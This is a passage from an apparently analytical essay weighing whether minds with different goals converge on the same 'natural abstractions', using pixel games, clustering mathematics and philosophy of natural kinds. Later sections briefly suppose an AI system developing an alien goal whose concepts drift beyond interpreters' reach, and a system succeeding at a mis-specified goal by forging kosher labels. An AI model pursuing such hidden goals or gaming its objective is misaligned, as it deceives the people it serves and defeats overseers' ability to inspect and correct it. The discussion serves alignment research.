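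The difference between the two agents is goal-relativity by the tests set out earlier. Extra memory would not remove it, since neither agent would score better by adding the other's division to its own. Salience filtering can't explain it, because both agents see every pixel and the boards come from the same distribution.

But it is weak evidence about whether the *world* contains natural abstractions, because this world contains almost none. Each pixel's colour is independent of all the others, so someone who saw 35 pixels would still have to guess the last one. No hidden variable connects the parts of the board, and the only natural latent is a constant. "Top half" describes the starting boards no better than "inner square" or any other set of pixels. One commenter on Harwood's post objected that, if we treat the board as the environment and the agents as outside it, all four regions belong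 to the goals rather than to the environment. The agents do share the features that the game itself fixes, since both need to represent where the cursor is, what colour lies under it, and what moving and flipping do.

A fairer version of the game would give the board some structure that isn't part of either goal. Suppose that before each round a hidden coin toss decides whether the left half is mostly black or mostly white, and each pixel there has a 90 per cent chance of being the chosen colour. A second toss does the same for the right half. Agents see only the pixel under the cursor and have too few moves to visit every pixel. After looking at three pixels on the left, either agent could guess the colour of any other pixel there and be right about 88 per cent of the time. That would help both A and B decide where to move, so both would have reason to form the concept "mostly black on the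 left". If trained agents learned that concept as well as their own divisions, goals would have added concepts to a shared stock, much as "things to take from a burning house" adds to concepts like "dog". If they did well without it, Harwood would have a much stronger counterexample.

### The argument from general capability

Wentworth answered Harwood in the comments. He agreed that minds must live in mostly the same environment if they are to converge. Their senses can differ, though the more they differ, the more capable the minds have to be. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He did not accept that minds must have similar goals. He wrote that one of the most standard ways the hypothesis could turn out false is if minds with different goals don't converge. But he added that the goals and the environment must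 reward fairly general abilities, and that the mind must actually acquire them. A weaker or more specialised agent will use only some of the natural abstractions.

In his exchange with Soto, Wentworth explains why he expects general minds to converge. With some goals, an agent learns only late what it will need to do. He compares this to a game whose players discover how to win partway through. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build tools that will be useful whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Such an agent should learn many natural abstractions in advance and be able to pick up others as needed. Wentworth claims that humans are already like this. If an AI developed a goal about "molecular squiggles", its concept of them would be strange to us, but he thinks he could probably understand it once he paid attention.

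Soto described the same idea in terms of senses. People can't see infrared, but they can build a thermal camera and then think about heat almost as if they saw it. As minds extend their reach this way, the peculiarities of their original senses and goals should matter less. Soto found this reasonable and said he would eventually like more quantitative arguments for it.

This is partly right, because uncertainty about a goal has the same effect as having several goals. In the room with the lamp and the window, an agent that didn't yet know whether light or air would bring the reward would have to keep track of both.

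The pixel game shows a limit of that argument. Suppose an agent sees the board and must store a summary before learning which pattern it should produce. There are 2³⁶ possible patterns, or about 69 billion, and a random board can't be compressed, so the only safe summary is a list of all 36 colours. Every fully general agent would arrive at the same representation, but it would be the board itself rather than an abstraction. Being ready for any goal leads to shared *concepts* only if most possible goals depend on some simpler structure in the environment.

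Real minds also have to limit what they learn before they know what they'll need. The commenter who objected to the gas example argues that minds with the same *potential* goals will still learn different things if they have different *actual* goals. The commenter also distinguishes two abilities that Wentworth treats as one. The first is learning a new abstraction when the learner's own goal requires it, in which case the goal guides what to observe and which summaries to try. The second is working out an abstraction that a different mind uses for an unknown goal, where the learner has much less guidance. That abstraction may also depend on many layers of simpler ones that the learner lacks, and a learner with limited time may never acquire them.

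Harwood uses honeybees to illustrate the difficulty. Bees dance to tell other bees where flowers are, and people can now understand a description of the dance. But reaching that point took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. Harwood objects that it is strange to call this natural convergence.

Another commenter on Soto's post asks whether anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. An outsider can easily learn the basic rule for land animals, which is that they must have split hooves and chew the cud. But almost nobody would form the category without the religious purpose, because hardly anything else depends on whether an animal has both traits. The example supports Wentworth's claim that people can pick up one another's concepts, but it counts against the idea that they would have formed the same ones independently.

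These examples weaken the hypothesis more than Wentworth's reply suggests. He originally wrote that many kinds of mind *will learn to use* roughly the same concepts. If the reply covers only what capable minds could learn when necessary, it allows two minds to use almost entirely different concepts every day. Some concepts may also be hard for even a capable mind to learn. A reader of *The Plan* argues that "love" and "humour" may depend on how a human mind is built, in which case another kind of mind could study people closely and still find these concepts unnatural.

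### What would count against discreteness

A failure to converge across goals would be hard to use as a test, because a defender could always say that the agents were not capable or general enough. Wentworth's other prediction avoids this problem because it applies even to weak agents. He expects them to choose from the discrete set, so we should not find agents "using a continuum of abstractions". Researchers can look for a continuum in people and present-day models.

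One participant in the discussion of Harwood's post suggested thinking of discreteness in terms of how much effort different abstractions take to use. On a strong version of the hypothesis, that effort would change abruptly from one abstraction to the next. Wentworth preferred to say that a mind needs natural abstractions to reason correctly with little effort, and that without them it must either use enormous effort or be wrong.

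The examples from the start of the mathematics show how sharply the error added by moving a boundary can differ. When patches of ground are spread evenly from soft to firm, moving the boundary from its best position at 0.5 to 0.55 puts 5 per cent of the patches into the other category and raises the average error by only 3 per cent. For two equally common clusters with a gap between them, moving the boundary far enough to put 5 per cent of the items into the wrong category makes the average error about 32 times as large. A slight difference in goals could therefore justify moving the boundary between the patches, but only a very large difference could justify moving it that far into a cluster.

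An experiment could therefore change a learner's goal in small steps and watch the categories. Suppose the learner may form two categories of ground and cares about a single mixture of firmness and temperature,

m = x cos θ + y sin θ,

where x is firmness, y is temperature, and θ goes from 0 degrees (only firmness matters) to 90 degrees (only temperature matters). If the patches are spread evenly over the square, the best dividing line turns smoothly with θ. Every small change in the goal gives a slightly different pair of categories, which is the continuum that Wentworth does not expect.

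Now suppose that the patches form four equal, tight clusters at the corners of the square. The best grouping divides the clusters by firmness until θ reaches about 36 degrees. Between about 36 and 54 degrees, it separates one cluster, either the soft, cold one or the firm, warm one, from the other three. Above about 54 degrees, it divides the clusters by temperature. A full change of goal produces only four groupings, and each merges the same four clusters. This is a small model of Wentworth's view, in which the world determines the clusters and goals determine which of a few ways of grouping them is best.

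A jump does not establish discreteness, because the limit on categories can cause one too. When errors in firmness and temperature are penalized separately, as they were earlier, a tiny change in the ratio of the penalties can turn the best line by 90 degrees, even though the patches have no gaps between them. Harwood credits Alex Altair, a fellow researcher, with suggesting that small changes in goals might alter abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. That may be true of minds with ample capacity, but this example shows that it fails for a learner with two categories.

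The claim that the available concepts are discrete is weakest in continuous domains. Both the boundaries of colour terms and their best examples differ by degrees from one language to another, so the variation isn't limited to the edges of categories with fixed centres. Frequency of use may explain much of this variation, but the claim fails if the available concepts shade into one another, whatever leads people to use one rather than another.

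Wentworth's defenders could reply that the scale is the natural abstraction, not its divisions. Another commenter on Harwood's post says that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, because other cultures measured in cubits or yards. Similarly, hue could be natural while "blue" is only a convenient portion of it. The reply is plausible for colour and could be extended to firmness and probability. But it implies that "blue", "soft", "unlikely" and many other everyday words that divide a scale don't name natural abstractions, and Wentworth originally meant the hypothesis to cover the high-level concepts that people typically use.

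Defenders could also protect the claim of discreteness by adding a grouping to the list of concepts whenever someone finds a use for it. "Weed tree" crosses the botanists' categories, but the features of weed trees do tend to go together, so a defender could say it was on the list all along. If every useful grouping qualifies after the fact, no observation could count against the claim. To test it, a researcher would need to write the list from the structure of the data alone, before looking at which concepts learners with different goals form. The most damaging result for Wentworth would be that capable learners, given data with wide gaps between clusters, drew boundaries through the middle of the clusters and moved them slightly with each change of goal.

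## What each claim implies for natural abstractions

Researchers who look inside a trained model hope to find concepts they recognise, and some also hope to define the model's goal in terms of those concepts. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a system's model of the world represents human values accurately enough, its builders could add a simpler component that "points" to that representation as the thing to optimise. This would be far from a complete plan for a safe superintelligence, but it could be a key stage in one. If the system's concepts differ from ours, someone has to translate them first, which should be easier if the environment determines the concepts.

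### If interests only filter the data

If salience filtering is true of a concept, a model trained on human text may lack the concept because writers rarely mention it, as caption writers rarely mention left and right, or may divide its subject too coarsely. Wider data can fix both problems. Someone who finds an unfamiliar concept in the model can expect it to be a finer version of a familiar one, or a concept of something people have rarely had reason to describe, and could probably learn it from examples.

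Agreement between people and the model is also informative in this case. The writers' interests didn't place the boundary, so a person who learned it from the things themselves and a model that learned it indirectly through text both got it from the world. The exception is a filter that acts on several features jointly, like the one that left out every toss with two tails.

If frequency can move boundaries, as it seems to for colour words, wider data can also make a model's boundaries differ from people's. In the earlier example, people who record patches in proportion to their firmness divide soft from firm ground at 0.618, but a model with two categories that learns from an instrument's even survey of the same ground will put the boundary at 0.5. Although the survey is a fairer sample of the world, the model will disagree with people about roughly one patch in eight. A model with room for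 more categories could learn both boundaries if its training data also include the way people talk. Developers who want a model to follow instructions therefore have a reason to keep some of the human bias in the data.

### If aims determine the boundaries

If goal-relativity is true of a concept, we should expect a system to agree with people about it only if the system has similar aims or has copied how people with those aims sort things. Agreement is then evidence of shared aims or copying, and much weaker evidence about the world.

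More data alone would not make a system with different aims adopt our categories. The agent rewarded for light has no use for the window, however many rooms it sees. The same may be true in science. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall's *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (2014) discusses Robin Hendry's suggestion that chemists might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight, rather than by atomic number alone, if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions. She adds that scientists who cared only about how materials behave in centrifuges might have classified them by density. These scientists would have predicted and explained what interested them as well as real chemists do, so no failure would have pushed them towards our categories.

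This makes it risky to label a model's concepts with human words. Suppose a system has the walkers' concept of soft ground, and researchers test it in mountains where all the snow is powder and everything else is rock. The concept matches "snow" there, so they label it "snow". If they then use it to tell the system to clear snow from a desert road in winter, the system will shovel away loose sand and leave the wind-packed snow. The researchers needed to test cases that the two concepts classify differently, because more tests in the same mountains would only have made them more confident in the wrong label.

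Goals that mention human values face the same risk, but *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?* points out that the inputs to human values may be natural abstractions even if the values themselves are not. That would limit what the values could look like and make them easier to find. For instance, a system that can model serotonin and mood has much of what it needs to learn which side effects matter to a patient. The page also says that several natural abstractions may correspond to one human concept. An instruction to protect the fish in a bay could then fail even if every candidate concept is natural, because the system still has to infer whether its user meant to include the whales.

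### A system whose aims reshape its concepts

Soto raised a harder case in their conversation about the gas. Wentworth's main plan was to use natural abstractions to look inside an AI system, find the target of its internal search, and replace it with one that people choose. Soto asked why he wasn't worried that the abstractions would depend on the system's goals. By the time anyone looked, the system might have developed a goal about molecular squiggles, and some of its concepts might have changed to track the squiggles in ways people didn't understand.

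One answer is to check throughout training whether the concepts have started to change. Soto thought this could take a trillion checks if concepts depended strongly enough on goals, but doubted that the dependence was so strong. More hopefully, Soto also suggested that training on ordinary human-scale tasks shapes a system's concepts, which might make it hard for a very alien goal to form. If one did form, the system might lack the concepts to pursue it well, and so perform badly and lose the goal in further training.

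Checks give little warning if concepts change abruptly. In one example, a tiny change in the relative weight given to different errors turned the boundary between patches of ground by 90 degrees, and an inspector watching only the boundary would have seen no change before then.

It also matters whether a new goal makes the system discard its old concepts, as the agent rewarded for light can discard the window, or only makes them less prominent. Researchers can still find the less prominent concepts and use them to set a target, but they can't do this with discarded ones. Wentworth expects a dangerous and highly capable system to keep track of the most broadly relevant abstractions, which probably include most general properties of humans. One reason to expect this is that such a system would often need to predict what people will do.

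### Learning a concept in order to predict people

A system with no interest in religious law may still have to forecast what a shop will sell to people who observe it. Suppose that, in a given year, each of ten observant households independently has a 50 per cent chance of buying any particular permitted food and a 1 per cent chance of buying any particular forbidden one. A forbidden food is then more than 900 times as likely as a permitted one to be bought by none of the ten. The system can therefore learn the category from the purchases of a few households. Once it knows whether a food is permitted, knowing one household's choice doesn't help it predict another's.

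These are approximately the two conditions for a natural latent. "Kosher" can meet them in shoppers' behaviour even though it explains little about the animals. The metre can become useful in the same way. Competition pools and running tracks come in round numbers of metres, so anyone predicting their lengths has a reason to learn the unit.

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* used this idea to answer Harwood's pixel game. The commenter argues that if agents A and B play on the same board, a sufficiently capable A will learn "inner square" and "rim" because it needs to predict B. The pixel counts show what A would gain by learning them.

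| | Inner square (B wants black) | Rim (B wants white) |
|---|---|---|
| Top half (A wants black) | 8, both want black | 10, contested |
| Bottom half (A wants white) | 8, contested | 10, both want white |

Once the 18 pixels the agents agree on have the right colour, neither agent has any reason to change them. Suppose each agent has its own cursor. A loop through the contested pixels takes 20 moves, while a tour of the whole board takes 36. An agent that understands its rival can therefore return to the contested pixels much more often. Both agents now have a reason to distinguish all four groups.

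A might not learn "rim" as a separate concept. It could just remember which pixels keep changing back, then work out the rim from that and its own division of the board. A very simple agent could also ignore B and correct whatever it found under its cursor. The commenter's conclusion therefore depends on the agent being able to predict its rival and on prediction being worth the effort.

### Understanding a concept without acting on it

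A uses B's concept to predict B, but its own concept to decide what it wants, so it will still colour the board by halves even if it knows exactly where the rim is. Likewise, a wholesaler can know the kosher rules perfectly and still eat pork. If researchers find a concept of harm in a model, they have learned that the model can represent harm, but not that it tries to avoid it.

A concept learned by predicting people may also differ slightly from the concept those people use. Suppose a butcher sells pork under a false kosher label. Customers who keep kosher buy it because they believe it is permitted, so the best category for predicting sales is "food that customers believe is kosher", even though the customers want food that is actually kosher. If a system's builders gave it the first category as a goal, it could succeed by forging labels. Learning the second category would also help a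 system predict sales, since they will collapse if someone exposes the fraud. But the builders would still have to choose the right category, and the two agree in every case where nobody is mistaken.

Systems that deal with people can learn human concepts by predicting them, which supports a limited but useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. They have a reason to learn these concepts even if human purposes determined the boundaries. This applies especially to language models, which are trained to predict human writing. We therefore can't use language models' skill with human concepts to decide which of the two claims is right.

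The argument gives much less support to the original hypothesis, which was about how the physical world abstracts. If people are part of the environment, an observer can learn from it any concept that affects their behaviour, so hardly any human concept could count as a counterexample. The same commenter accepts that the honeybee's dance is a natural abstraction for anyone trying to understand bees, but only "in a trivial way". Harwood warns that the hypothesis could become trivial in a different way. If it applies only to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, it comes close to what he calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that systems identical in every respect will use the same abstractions.

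The version based on predicting people still makes claims that could be false. It implies that the more a human concept affects behaviour a system has to predict, the more readily the system will learn it. A distinction that matters to someone but never affects what they say or do would be hard to learn. A system that no longer had to deal with people would also have less need to keep their concepts.

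### Averaging over many goals

Another way to save the hypothesis is to define "natural" in a way that allows for different goals. Soto suggested calling a property natural if, on average, it is a good summary for most observers and goals. Soto recognised that "on average" would be hard to define, and that the definition would be of little use if different observers had very different abstractions.

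The mathematics of categories shows what the averaging does. Suppose goal g has distortion function d_g and weight w(g), and everyone must share one set of categories. The average loss is

Σ_g w(g) Σₓ p(x) d_g(x, c(x)) = Σₓ p(x) d̄(x, c(x)), where d̄ = Σ_g w(g) d_g.

The right-hand side is the loss of a single agent whose distortion function is d̄. Averaging therefore replaces many goals with one that depends on the weights. Suppose 60 per cent of the weight goes to agents who care only about firmness and 40 per cent to agents who care only about temperature. If the ground is spread evenly over both properties, the best two categories are soft and firm. Swapping the weights changes them to cold and warm.

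The weights matter much less where the world has clear clusters. If all the ground were either soft and cold or firm and warm, with a wide gap between the two, any mixture of these goals would give the same two categories. An average over goals can therefore identify some concepts that nearly everyone has reason to use, but where there are no clear clusters, the result depends on the weights.

### Categories that suit different inquirers

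Franklin-Hall has developed such an account of natural kinds. She rejects the simple view that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims. On that view, if people cared about animals only in order to follow the kosher laws, there would be just two natural kinds of animal. Three particular ceiling fans and a geranium would also form a natural kind if people's only aim were to pick out those four objects.

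If we count only scientific aims, such as prediction and explanation, we exclude these examples, but natural kinds still depend too much on what scientists happen to study. For example, tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives, so some animals' teeth are more like those of another species nearby than those of some members of their own species. Scientists who studied only the consequences of such features might not divide animals into species.

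She therefore proposes that natural kinds are "categorical bottlenecks", which must meet two conditions:

- the category serves actual inquirers well;
- it also serves most "neighbouring agents" well, meaning inquirers whose scientific aims and cognitive capacities differ somewhat from ours.

The category only has to be the best one for agents similar to us, not for every agent. An inquirer who shares all our aims except an interest in wombats is a close neighbour, while one who cares only about the relative speeds of animals is further away. Constellations fail the test because people could have divided the stars differently and navigated just as well. Neighbours who grew up with other constellations would also do better with their own.

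Franklin-Hall gives two reasons why bottlenecks exist. First, features cluster, so inquirers who study different features of the same things often arrive at the same groups. Second, some things play a part in many processes. Neurons help explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so scientists who study different behaviours can all need the concept of a neuron. This second reason adds to the mathematics of clusters, because a category can be widely useful for what its members do in larger systems as well as for how closely they resemble one another.

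Her account fits with many minds converging on the same concepts, but it does not make those concepts independent of minds. She calls it anti-realist because which kinds are natural depends partly on us. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, similarly argues that making human interests central to an account of kinds is compatible with conventionalism but not with traditional realism about kinds. A defender of natural abstractions who adopts such an account can still claim that the world explains much of the convergence, but not that it alone determines which abstractions count as natural.

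### Which goals count

Giving every possible goal equal weight would avoid favouring humans, but it may leave nothing to distinguish one category from another. In the pixel game, any division of the board into two groups exactly fits four of the patterns that an agent might want, because each group can be all black or all white. "Top half" and "bottom half" fit no more patterns than two groups of pixels picked at random. Similarly, Soto's essay *Why does generalization work?* argues that if someone shuffled the positions in a complete description of our universe, it could become extremely difficult to find molecules in it, or even to notice that nearby things affect one another.

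The goals therefore need some restriction or unequal weights. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes degrees of naturalness, based on how strongly a concept is favoured by algorithms that learn our universe efficiently. It makes each algorithm's weight *inversely* proportional to its efficiency, which would give the least efficient algorithms the most influence, presumably the reverse of what its author intended. Even with that corrected, someone still has to choose the goals by deciding how much each kind of event matters. The post defines learning the universe as learning to predict future events effectively, and an algorithm that is efficient at predicting the weather may be inefficient at predicting an election.

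The same post suggests that the most natural abstraction of human values is a minimal model of what different versions of those values have in common. One reader asked what such a model would be useful for, and a reply suggested that it would be an existentially safe goal for an AI system. This seems too optimistic without further argument, because the common part may be very small. "Top half" and "inner square" have no information in common, so a minimal model of those two divisions would be empty. Even where versions of human values overlap more, the model would give no guidance on cases where they disagree, and a system that acts in the world can't always avoid those cases.

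Franklin-Hall considers only goals close to ours, and she accepts that we decide how to measure closeness and where to set the cutoff. If we include only agents almost identical to us, convergence is nearly guaranteed and therefore uninformative. As we include more distant agents, convergence becomes more informative, but fewer categories are likely to qualify. Her restriction to scientific aims also limits how well her account applies here, because Wentworth and Harwood disagree partly about agents that want to change the world, not just explain it.

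*Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) criticises theories of natural kinds, including Franklin-Hall's, for paying too little attention to how scientists actually classify things. For AI systems, researchers could respond by training agents with many different goals in the same environment and recording which concepts each agent uses. Instead of choosing a single cut-off, they could report how far the agents' goals can move from ours before each concept stops being useful. This would show, for instance, whether "tree" stays useful under larger changes than "weed tree" does. They would still need a way to measure the distance between goals. Franklin-Hall doubts that any ranking of categories by objectivity could itself be objective, because it would require an objective way to tell one point of view from another.
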